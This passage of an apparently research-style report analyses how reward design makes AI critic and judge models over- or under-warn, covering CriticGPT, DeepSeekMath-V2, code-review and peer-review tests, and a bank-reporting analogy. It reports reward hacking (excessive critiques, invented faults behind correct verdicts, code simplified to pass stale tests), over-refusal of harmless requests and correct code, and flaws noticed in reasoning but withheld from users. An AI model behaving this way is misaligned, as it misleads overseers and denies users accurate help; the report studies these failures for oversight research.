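In a test on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, recall was the most accurate measure for telling good critiques from bad, at 94%. But when they used it as a reward, the judge model learned to exploit it by writing excessive critiques. They chose F1 instead, and counted only core arguments so that nitpicks would earn no reward. A measure that works well on critiques not optimised for it can therefore fail once a model is trained on it.

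### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Most people would rather a critic raise a false alarm than miss a serious fault, and it seems natural to build that preference into the reward. Under the threshold rule, doing so should produce more flags and more false alarms, with no gain in discriminability. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang et al., 2025) comes close to testing this directly.

In their setting one model, the actor, answers a maths problem, a critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. They trained critics of three billion parameters on grade-school word problems with three different rewards:

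- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
- The correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original one.
- 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The critics trained on whether the revised answer was right, or on the change in correctness, became too conservative. They spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. The critic given five times the reward for a repair became too aggressive. It repaired more wrong answers, but the rate at which it spoiled right ones didn't fall as it should have. In every case the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind, as happens when a critic's criterion shifts.

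Whether a critic gains by objecting depends partly on how the actor responds. Let s be the chance that an objection leads the actor to fix a wrong answer, and h the chance that it leads the actor to spoil a right one. If all right final answers earn the same reward, objecting raises the critic's expected reward only when the odds that the answer is wrong exceed h/s. If the actor is easy to mislead and bad at repairs, the critic does best by keeping quiet. Subtracting the original answer's score from the reward doesn't change the threshold, because the critic can't change the original answer. If the critic instead gets 1 for a repair and 0.2 for a right answer left alone, the required odds fall to a fifth of h/s.

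Xi and colleagues got better results by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded it only for correctly judging the original answer. The second also rewarded it for a correct revision, with a smaller reward for the verdict. The trained critic judged 87% of answers to the word problems correctly, compared with 75–78% for critics trained by other methods. During the first stage, it improved on both right and wrong answers, so it had become better at telling them apart and had not just changed how readily it warned.

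*ReCrit* (2026) addresses the same tension through its reward weights. The model gets the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and the largest penalty for making a right answer wrong. It gets a small reward for keeping a right answer and a small penalty for leaving a wrong one uncorrected. That last penalty is deliberately small because a larger one could teach the model to revise blindly. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar drift outside criticism, in which models exploited unequal rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests.

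Penalizing a critic heavily for misses can be reasonable if it will be used during training, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. It becomes a problem if the same critic is then used to review work for developers, because each false alarm wastes a person's attention. OpenAI keeps its training-time reviewer separate from the one it gives to users.

### Banks that report everything

Economists had a formal account of this problem before anyone trained a critic model. American banks must send the government a report on any transaction they find suspicious. The government has fined banks tens of millions of dollars for failing to report, but doesn't fine them for reporting honest customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how a bank responds to these incentives.

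A transfer is money laundering with probability α. The bank can pay m to examine it and get a high or low signal, which is right with probability δ. Filing a report costs c. The government sees only whether there is a report, not the signal, and then decides how hard to investigate. Its effort is the probability that it discovers the truth. If it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine F.

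Consider a bank that has examined a transfer and received a low signal. There is still some chance, β₀, that the transfer is laundering, and the government investigates unreported transfers with effort I₀. The bank will report the transfer anyway if the expected fine exceeds the cost of a report:

β₀ × I₀ × F > c

As an invented example, let one transfer in ten be laundering and the signal be right 90% of the time. The bank is then the equivalent of Critic A. If it reports only high signals, half of its reports are right, and 1.2% of the transfers it doesn't report are laundering. Say that examining a transfer and filing a report cost $100 each, and that the government investigates 82% of reported transfers and 2% of the others. (In the model, the best effort is proportional to the probability of laundering, so the efforts differ by a factor of 41.) What the bank does depends on the fine:

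- Below about $66,000, the fine is too small to make the bank examine transfers in the first place.
- Between about $66,000 and $410,000, the bank examines every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones. The government prosecutes 74% of the laundering.
- Above $410,000, the bank reports every transfer. A report no longer says anything about which transfers are suspicious, so the government spreads its effort evenly and prosecutes 16% of the laundering.

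The government would also prosecute 16% if it received no reports. This is worse than having no fines, because the bank still spends money on examining and reporting. The harm occurs even though the bank examines everything, its signal is as accurate as before, and each report is a sensible response to the fine.

Oddly, the model implies that the fine should go down when laundering becomes more harmful. The government should then investigate more, which makes a fine of the same size put more pressure on the bank. Takáts also recommends charging banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative and the bank doesn't suffer from that loss.

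His evidence is only suggestive. Fines in the United States rose steeply after 2001, and the yearly increase in reports from banks and similar institutions more than doubled, from about 20,000 in 1997–2000 to about 45,000 in 2001–2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But many other things changed in American law enforcement after September 2001, and national figures can't show how much the higher fines contributed.

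*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used better data, including records of individual inspections and reports in Italy. It compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks reported more, as the theory predicts, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is evidence against the idea that any extra pressure dilutes reports, although it fits the model if Italian banks were still in the range where more pressure produces better information.

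The central argument also applies to a trained critic. If the critic is penalized heavily for misses and not at all for flags, it does best by flagging on very little evidence, so each flag carries very little information. A penalty for each flag can be added directly to the critic's reward, and it works the same way as charging a bank for each flag.

The government can't easily fine banks for false reports, because it would have to establish that a transaction was innocent, but a developer can include clean controls in the training set and penalise every false alarm on them. The same problem arises when the developer learns only about misses, for instance because users complain about missed bugs but never report needless comments.

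In the model, a bank's report also can't convey how suspicious the transfer looked. A critic can state a probability, grade the severity and quote the evidence, which would remove much of the loss if the grades were informative. If it describes every fault in the same grave language, the overseer, like the government in the model, can't tell which reports deserve the most attention. The bank also adjusts to a new fine at once, while a critic keeps the threshold it learned until somebody changes it. Finally, a critic can make up a fault, but the bank in Takáts's model reports only real transactions.

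### Right verdicts, invented faults

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, writes and checks mathematical proofs. The paper *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's verifier learned to invent faults without ever giving a wrong verdict.

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from maths competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to list the problems in a proof and then give a grade. Its reward was the product of two parts. The format part was 1 if the response had the required form and 0 if it did not. The score part compared the verifier's grade s′ with the expert's grade s:

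R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This formula does not take the list of problems into account. Suppose a proof skips a necessary case in its fourth step and the expert gave it 0.5. A verifier that finds the missing case but considers it fatal and grades the proof 0 earns half the reward, while another that overlooks it, objects to a correct calculation in the second step, and grades the proof 0.5 earns the full reward.

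The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because a sound proof has a grade of 1, which is hard to combine with a list of serious faults. The verifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate could therefore both look excellent, with no change in criterion or discriminability, while many of its objections were fictional. An evaluator would find the fictional objections only by checking the claims in the text.

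Shao and colleagues responded with meta-verification, in which a second model reviews the critique. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again on the scale 0, 0.5 and 1, according to whether the faults existed and whether they justified the verifier's grade. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to reproduce these judgments, and then made its grade a third factor in the verifier's reward:

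R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the factors multiply, a correct grade with entirely invented reasons now earns nothing. On proofs held back for testing, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its grades stayed as accurate as before, so the improvement seems to have come from the reasons alone.

But those quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so some of the gain could come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly and an expert would not. It would be stronger evidence if experts had counted the invented faults before and after. The finished system's results, which experts graded, offer indirect support. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, and when it failed to solve a problem,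 it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof.

Meta-verification also let the researchers label new proofs without people. The verifier wrote many independent analyses of each proof, and each analysis that reported a fault went through several meta-verifications, with a majority needed to confirm it. If enough analyses with the lowest grade were confirmed, the proof received that grade. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received a grade of 1. Unclear cases were discarded or went to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

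Running many analyses of a proof makes a missed fault less likely, but it also produces more false objections, so it is practical only with meta-verification to check them. If each of 64 analyses had an independent 5% chance of inventing a fault, 96% of sound proofs would receive at least one false objection. Meta-verification checks only what a critique claims and can't find faults the critique left out, so it doesn't replace running many analyses.

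DeepSeek's model also had the opposite fault. When the proof-writing model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors. The researchers made about a quarter of its reward depend on honest self-assessment, so that it earned more reward by admitting an error than by hiding it.

Rewarding judge models only for their verdicts seems to cause problems outside maths too. Wang and colleagues measured how often judges picked the better of two answers but gave critiques that did not match those of human reviewers. The mismatch occurred in 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a smaller model trained as a judge. In one example, the judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution but called both factually correct, whereas the human reviewer had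 rejected the worse one for its historical errors. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so training often reinforces whatever reasoning came with a lucky guess.

Wang and colleagues trained one judge with a reward only for its choices, and another with an added reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. The first judge's critiques used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for the second, and relied more on words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". A critique made of such words would do badly in a swap test because it fits almost any answer.

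### Rewarding critiques that lead to repairs

RefCritic takes a different route to better reasons. Instead of asking a second model whether the critique is true, it measures whether the critique helps. The reward has two parts:

R = R_verdict + λ × R_repair

R_verdict is 1 if the critic correctly judges whether a solution is right or wrong. R_repair applies only when the critic correctly judges a solution wrong. The solving model then rewrites the solution eight times using the critique, and R_repair is the share of rewrites that are right. The weight λ was 0 for the first 600 training steps, to save the compute needed for the rewrites, and 1 for the next 300.

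This reward gives the critic some incentive to identify real faults, because an invented fault is less likely to lead to a repair. The incentive is weaker than in meta-verification. A solving model that is told only that its answer is wrong may start again and succeed, and the critique then earns credit regardless of its content. The reward also ignores what the critic writes about correct solutions.

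RefCritic's reward also pushes the critic slightly toward flagging. With λ at 1, approving a right solution earns 1, while flagging a wrong one earns 1 plus the share of rewrites that succeed. If a fifth succeed, the best threshold L falls by a sixth, and it can fall by at most half. This is much weaker than the five-to-one ratio that made Xi and colleagues' critic aggressive. RefCritic's main results combine both kinds of error, so we can't tell from them whether the threshold moved.

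The measured benefit of the repair reward is modest. On AIME 2025, one solving model got 21.2% of problems right after a round of criticism from a critic trained with the repair reward, compared with 19.6% when the critic had the same amount of extra training on verdicts alone. For a critic built on a stronger model, adding the repair stage raised scores on one of three maths tests by about a point and left scores on the other two about the same or slightly lower.

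Other work supports the combination, at least in principle. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) compares rewards for a critic of generated web pages and finds that training in stages on both correct verdicts and helpfulness works better than rewarding only one of them or mixing the two from the start.

A critic can become less useful if its training stops while the model it checks goes on learning, even if its reward is well designed. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic proposes test cases to expose errors in programs. After its training stopped, its tests became minor variations of earlier ones, and the programming model learned to pass them by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs. Such a critic may still have a sensible threshold and give honest reasons, but its discriminability falls because the faults have changed. The effect here was small, with 92.1% of programs correct,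 compared with 93.3% when the critic kept learning.

### Training conditions and the drift they predict

| Training condition | Predicted drift | What changes | Has anyone tested the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every training item is faulty | Flags too much | Criterion; also discriminability if there are no sound items | Not in the studies discussed here; it follows from the threshold formula |
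| Examples to imitate, with no reward for critiques | Approves too much | Mainly criterion | Yes, by Xu and colleagues, in one small model |
| Reward for the share of known issues mentioned | Too many comments, many of them trivial or wrong | Criterion for each comment; invented detail | Yes, Wang and colleagues saw excessive critiques |
| Repairing a wrong answer earns far more than leaving a right one alone | Objects too much | Criterion | Yes, by Xi and colleagues, in a small model on simple maths |
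| Reward only for a right answer after revision | Objects too little when the actor is bad at repairs | Criterion | Partly; Xi and colleagues saw the drift but did not isolate the reason |
| Misses punished and flags free | Flags everything once the penalty is large enough | Criterion | For banks only, with mixed evidence from Takáts and Gara and colleagues |
| Reward for the verdict alone | Right verdicts with false, trivial or generic reasons | Invented detail | Largely; Shao and colleagues found the loophole, but their own meta-verifier measured the improvement |
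| Reward for the verdict, plus a bonus for repairs to wrong answers | Flags slightly too much, with more useful reasons | Criterion; less invented detail | Partly; Tang and colleagues measured the repairs but not the change in threshold |
| Critic stays fixed while the model it checks keeps training | Misses new kinds of fault | Discriminability | Yes, in *RLAC*, with a small effect |

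## Tests of LLM critics, alone and with human reviewers

### CriticGPT

The best-known test of a large language model (LLM) as a critic is McAleese and colleagues' study of CriticGPT. They trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and tested it on code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. An earlier study by Saunders and colleagues, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), also trained models to write critiques, but the models were smaller.

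The researchers used two sets of faulty programs. Contractors created the "inserted" bugs by editing ChatGPT's code, and wrote down what they had broken. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The "detected" bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a rater had noticed during ordinary training work. They were more natural than the inserted bugs, but less severe on average and easier for people to find.

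Raters then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written each one. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons on the detected bugs and in more than 80% on the inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors made fewer comments, and some didn't know the software library involved.

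Raters can prefer a critique that contains false claims. CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did, and McAleese and colleagues called the absolute rate still quite high. The nitpick figures are less reliable than the others because raters agreed less about what counts as a nitpick than about whether a critique had caught the known bug.

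Every program in both sets had a known bug, so neither set can be used to measure a false-alarm rate or d′. The closest thing to a test on sound work used ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT found a problem in such an answer, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, the figure was 6%. So CriticGPT found serious faults that people had overlooked, but about three-quarters of its objections to these answers were false or too minor to matter much. Some of the increase from 6% to 24% may have come from critiques that persuaded people of faults that weren't there.

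Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model that can recognize a poor answer can also point out the flaw. McAleese and colleagues tested this by training separate classifiers to predict only whether a contractor had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model's written critique can therefore identify bugs that a yes-or-no verdict misses, so a test that counts only verdicts can underestimate a critic.

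### Trading missed bugs for invented ones

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also the more likely it was to include a nitpick or an invented problem. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search. The search program forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It samples four versions, keeps the two that a reward model scores highest, and then makes the critic quote another passage. (The reward model is a separate model that predicts how people would rank the critiques.) After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the program picks the one with the highest total:

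reward score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages)

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique with four comments has 0.7. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins, 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one wins, 1.5 to 1.4. The bonus works much like the threshold in signal detection theory, but it controls how readily the critic adds a comment rather than how readily it flags a program. The researchers tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five comments per critique, and CriticGPT normally used the one that gave four. A developer can change the setting without retraining the critic.

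Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious, and on detected bugs its critiques could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's. But it was also a better critic, with higher precision and higher recall on those bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help human raters most, because it was too expensive to collect a separate set of ratings and train a separate model at each setting.

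### Contractors working with CriticGPT

In the team experiments, contractors started with a critique by CriticGPT and could edit it freely. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added their own.

The teams wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems. The contractors seem mainly to have removed bad points from CriticGPT's critiques, while adding few valid new ones. Even so, no setting of the length bonus let the model match the teams' combination of completeness and accuracy.

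The filtering made little difference to the overall ratings. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided people's in 60% of comparisons and CriticGPT's alone in 63%, and the margins of error overlap. Either the raters did not much mind CriticGPT's extra false claims, or they missed some of them.

### Correct code that models reject

Tests that include correct work show that some models object to a large share of it. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three LLMs a description of what a Python function should do and a correct implementation, then asked whether the code met the description. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 48% of the correct programs from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. It rejected 89% when it also had to explain any fault and fix it.

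All the programs in that test were correct, so a model that approved everything would have got a perfect score. A follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), paired each correct program with a buggy version and tested five models. It treats correct code as the signal, so its false negatives are called false alarms in this report. The table converts its HumanEval results, using the correction for perfect scores to calculate d′ and c.

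| Model | Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.55 | −0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Verdict, explanation, fix | 100% | 73.2% | 2.13 | −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.55 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict, explanation, fix | 99.4% | 36.0% | 2.72 | −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 91.5% | 25.6% | 2.00 | −0.35 |
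| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict, explanation, fix | 94.5% | 34.1% | 1.98 | −0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Verdict only | 93.3% | 35.9% | 1.83 | −0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Verdict, explanation, fix | 95.1% | 48.8% | 1.66 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict only | 82.9% | 57.3% | 0.76 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict, explanation, fix | 93.9% | 84.1% | 0.53 | −1.26 |

All five models were biased toward rejecting code with the simplest prompt, and the longest prompt increased that bias in every model. Their ability to tell buggy code from correct code, measured by d′, changed much less. GPT-4o's d′ fell the most, but that estimate is rough because the model missed no bugs with the longest prompt. Llama could barely distinguish buggy programs from correct ones and rejected most programs.

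Half the programs in this test were buggy. If only one in ten were buggy, and GPT-4o's rejection rates for buggy and for correct programs stayed the same, 29% of its rejections would be right with the short prompt and 13% with the long one, barely above the 10% it would get by rejecting programs at random.

The effect is more surprising because the model gives its verdict before its explanation. Unless it reasons privately before it answers, the explanation can't be what leads it to reject the code. The request alone seems to lower the model's threshold for rejecting code, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that something is broken. The effect isn't universal. When Jin and Chen asked Mistral for an explanation without a fix, it rejected slightly less of the correct HumanEval code and missed more bugs.

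A long prompt doesn't necessarily produce more objections. In the 2025 experiments, one prompt told the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two point by point. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52%. But the test included no buggy programs, so the model may have become more accurate or just more lenient.

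Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections. Almost half (48%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement missing from the description, 13% were claims of a boundary error, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and 12% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so over-warning in this test consisted mostly of false warnings, and a filter for nitpicks would have removed few of them.

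We can be more confident in the direction of the effect than in the exact rates. GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct programs in the 2025 paper and 26% in the 2026 paper, though both used the same benchmark and a yes-or-no question. Results also vary by benchmark. On MBPP, where most task descriptions are a sentence long, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of correct programs with the simplest prompt, and its d′ was only about 1.3. Some of those rejections may be fair objections to an ambiguous description. The tests also used short programs and older models, so the figures can't be applied to the code reviewers that companies use in late 2026.

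### Flawed requests that models accept

Models under-warned in a test where their main job was not criticism. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that the models could not properly fulfil. In one example, a user wants a news article that takes less than three minutes to read, but the model's data contains no reading times. A good answer would point this out. The prompts did not tell the models to look for problems.

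As a control, the researchers paired 400 flawed requests with sound versions that differed only in the flaw, and collected 4,400 responses to each set. The models objected in 24 responses to the sound requests (0.55%) and 2,176 responses to the flawed ones (49.45%). Across all models, sensitivity (d′) was 2.53 and response bias (c) was 1.28.

That d′ is almost the same as GPT-4o's when it gave only a verdict on HumanEval code, but GPT-4o was biased toward objecting, while these models were biased against objecting. The tasks are too different for the similar d′ to show that the models are equally able.

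An objection from these models is strong evidence that a request is flawed, with a likelihood ratio of about 91. If one request in ten were flawed, 91% of their objections would be right. But an answer without an objection would reassure a user only modestly, because about 5% of the requests the models accepted without comment would still be flawed, compared with 10% of all requests.

Objecting more readily would probably help, because the models notice more flaws than they mention. For seven of the models, Chen and colleagues could score the reasoning separately from the final answer. They divided each model's responses into ten groups by the length of the reasoning. In the seventh group, where detection was highest, the reasoning identified the flaw in 84% of cases and the answer mentioned it in 63%. At least a quarter of the flaws identified in that group were therefore never mentioned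 to the user. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning correctly identified a contradiction, but the model then answered as if there were none. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for the reasoning, so some of the doubts that the models left out of their answers may have been about sound requests.

The threshold accounts for only part of the under-warning. The models objected to 77% of requests that relied on unavailable information, but to only 10% of those that left out something essential. If the false-alarm rate was the same for both kinds, d′ was about 3.3 for the first and 1.3 for the second. Missing information seems to be hard to spot, or easy to mistake for a lack of preference.

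The pooled figures also average over large differences between models. Of the full set of 4,623 flawed requests, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each detected about 60%, while two older Llama models detected about 20%. LLM judges scored the responses and agreed with human annotators on 83% of the 500 that people checked. Errors at that rate matter little to the hit rate, but they could easily affect a false-alarm rate of half a per cent if any fell on sound requests.

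### Tool calls and proofs

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that involve calling software tools. The last step in the record of the task so far was sometimes correct and sometimes contained a planted error, such as the wrong tool or a wrong value. The model had to recognise any error and then continue the task. Weaker models often called a correct step an error, which the researchers call "over-reflection". GPT-4o scored 79% on error detection, a small Llama 3 model 56%, and Ministral 8B 46%. These scores combine correct and faulty steps, so hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ can't be calculated from them.

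The same models that raised false alarms also missed real errors, which suggests that they had trouble telling errors from correct work, and not only a low threshold for raising an alarm. Most planted errors made the tool return an error message, which helped the model recognise that something had gone wrong. Choosing the wrong tool but using it correctly produced no such message, and models overlooked this error, or corrected it without acknowledging it, more often than any other.

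Huang and colleagues also found that models performed better when allowed to reason step by step. This doesn't contradict Jin and Chen's result, because a model that gives its verdict first can use its explanation only to defend that verdict, not to reach it.

Critics based on much stronger models still make both kinds of error. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a mathematical proof and another criticises it. The first then revises the proof until the critic accepts it or the time or money runs out. The team entered the system in FirstProof, a challenge of ten research problems without published solutions. Expert referees judged its proofs of six problems correct, up to minor revisions, but the critic had rejected one of those six at every stage. On another problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees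 rejected because a central claim had no support.

Both errors may have been about severity. A proof that needs minor revisions has faults, and a critic that can only accept or reject cannot indicate that they are small. The researchers later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to assess the bad proof again. The model partly identified the weak point but rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. It changed its assessment after seeing a human solution.

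Schmitt and colleagues used one critic that kept the whole conversation and saw each revision, and required a fresh critic with no history to confirm any acceptance. On one problem, the critic with the history accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, and fresh critics rejected all seven. A critic that has watched an author respond to its objections may become too willing to accept the result, but the evidence for this comes from a single problem. The study also covered only a handful of proofs, far too few for reliable hit and false-alarm rates.

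### Reviews of strong and weak papers

A critic that found the same weaknesses in every research paper would fail the swap test. The studies of LLM peer review described here compare reviews of strong and weak papers instead of running that test.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, had five LLMs review 1,683 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. They counted the scientific terms, such as methods and tasks, in each part of a review. For ICLR 2025, the weaknesses section of human reviews averaged 9.1 terms for good papers and 13.7 for weak ones, an increase of 50%. In GPT-4o's reviews, the average rose only from 3.7 to 3.9. GPT-4o also wrote about as much on the strengths of weak papers as on those of good ones, while human reviewers wrote much less about the strengths of weak papers. GPT-4o's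 criticism therefore varied very little with the quality of the paper, though a count of terms can't show whether it named the same weaknesses each time.

The scores in these older reviews were too generous to be informative. Li and colleagues found that the models overrated weak papers in particular. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports the same for GPT-5-mini, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) finds that scores in fully LLM-generated reviews barely rise as papers get better. More recent models may do better. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), all three LLMs tested on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones.

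An AI reviewer that gives useful scores may not give useful comments. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 20 of his own group's past computer-architecture submissions. Ten simulated reviewers read each paper, each with instructions to return five to ten comments. Every paper received between 89 and 98 comments, close to the maximum of 100. The number of comments therefore depended on the instructions and hardly at all on the paper.

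On average, 29 of the 94 comments matched nothing that the human reviewers had written. The AI reviews covered 85% of the human reviewers' points. Neither result differed significantly between accepted and rejected papers, but 20 papers are too few to reveal a modest difference. Wu calls the unmatched comments false alarms, but some may be valid points that the human reviewers missed. Nearly every paper has some weakness, so there are no flawless papers to use as controls in calculating a real false-alarm rate or d′. Opus 4.7 also decided which comments matched, so it was partly evaluating its own reviews.

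In Wu's results, adding simulated reviewers increased coverage of the human points but gave the reader more comments to read, and a larger share of the added comments were unmatched. Four reviewers covered 72% of the human points with 38 comments, of which 9 (24%) were unmatched. Six more reviewers raised coverage by 13 percentage points and added 56 comments, of which 20 (36%) were unmatched.

The model also tended to exaggerate. When it made the same point as a human reviewer, it rated the problem more severe in 40% of cases and less severe in 17%. Although the number of comments was not informative, ranking them helped identify points that human reviewers had also made. Wu's program grouped similar comments and ranked the groups by severity and by how many simulated reviewers agreed. The top ten groups contained 56% of the human points that the AI reviews had covered, twice as many as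 ten random groups.

### Which tasks and prompts go with which error

In these tests, models tend to object too much when the prompt makes finding faults the task, and too little when it presents the work as acceptable and asks for something else. Jin and Chen's requests for a fix and Wu's quota of comments both imply that there is something to find. In RPCBench, a user who asks for a recommendation assumes that there is one to give. In Jain and colleagues' study, models that judged whether someone else's comments on code were valid also approved too many of them.

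The kind of fault also matters. Models miss things that are absent, such as an unstated preference or an error message that never appeared. When they object to correct work, they often do so by adding a requirement of their own or imagining an input on which the code might fail.

Jin and Chen's experiment is the strongest evidence that the prompt matters, because they changed the prompt while keeping the model and the code the same. Comparisons between different tests are much weaker evidence, because Jin and Chen used models from 2024 and 2025, while most of those in RPCBench are from 2026, and changes in training could have moved the threshold in either direction. A critic's threshold on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its threshold on another, even if the model is the same.

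### Do more precise critiques make people more accurate?

Researchers could test this directly by giving human reviewers the same mixture of faulty and sound work, with AI critiques that all catch, say, 80% of the faults but differ in how many of their claims are true. They would then measure the reviewers' own hit and false-alarm rates. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. Without one, we can't tell how many false claims a critique can contain before reviewers would do better working alone.

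*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used LLMs to worsen accurate human critiques of video captions in one respect at a time, making them less accurate, less complete or less constructive. The method would suit a test with human reviewers, but here the critiques went to a captioning model.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques helped people find the right answer, but did not vary the critiques' precision. They showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, and one critique per solution was not enough to find the remaining bugs. The study used an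 early critic without the search method, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It does show that the kind of critic raters like on ordinary code can fail to improve people's decisions on harder code.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) is more encouraging. In one experiment, a small model answered maths questions from the Chinese university entrance exam and got 46% right. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued an AI critique of the answers were right 56% of the time. In some other comparisons, people were also faster and more confident when they worked on critiques instead of answering the questions themselves. Greater confidence helps only if accuracy also rises, and the improvement in accuracy here was small.

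People may also agree with each other more because they have all read the same kind of critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a paper submitted to ICLR 2025. The original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who supervised AI critiques rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. One of them went back to the manuscript and warned that the AI critique could be biased. Eight ratings are too few to establish that the AI critiques moved ratings toward the middle. A paper also has no correct rating, so the trial can't show whether the closer agreement was an improvement.

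## How people respond to unreliable warnings in experiments

Psychologists studied unreliable alarms for decades before there were AI critics. In a typical experiment, participants do a task that needs constant attention, such as keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, while an alarm signals possible problems elsewhere. When many of the alarms are false, participants usually respond more slowly or less often. The experiments show less clearly why this happens, and what would help depends on the reason.

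### Three explanations for ignored warnings

An overseer who ignores warnings may be acting reasonably, having learned that few are correct and decided that checking them isn't worth the effort. In that case, they would heed warnings again if a larger share were correct.

Another explanation is that the overseer wants to check every warning but lacks the time, because the warnings arrive too fast or other duties get in the way.

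Or the overseer may be desensitised. After enough warnings, a new one no longer catches their attention or feels urgent, even if they would still say it deserves a check.

| Change in the overseer's situation | Reasonable discounting | Lack of time | Desensitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warnings are right, but just as many arrive | Responds more, after noticing the change | Little change | Little change at first |
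| Some other duties go away | Little change if there was already time | Responds more | Little change |
| Warnings continue for months at the same rate and precision | No change | No change | Responds less and less |
| Missing a fault becomes more expensive | Responds more | Little change | Little change |

Discounting and lack of time overlap in practice, because a busy person has to give up more work to check a warning than an idle person does. The term "alarm fatigue" doesn't distinguish between the three.

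### When ignoring a warning is a mistake

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, and a missed fault costs 500 minutes of repair work later. If a check always finds the fault, it pays whenever:

precision × 500 > 10

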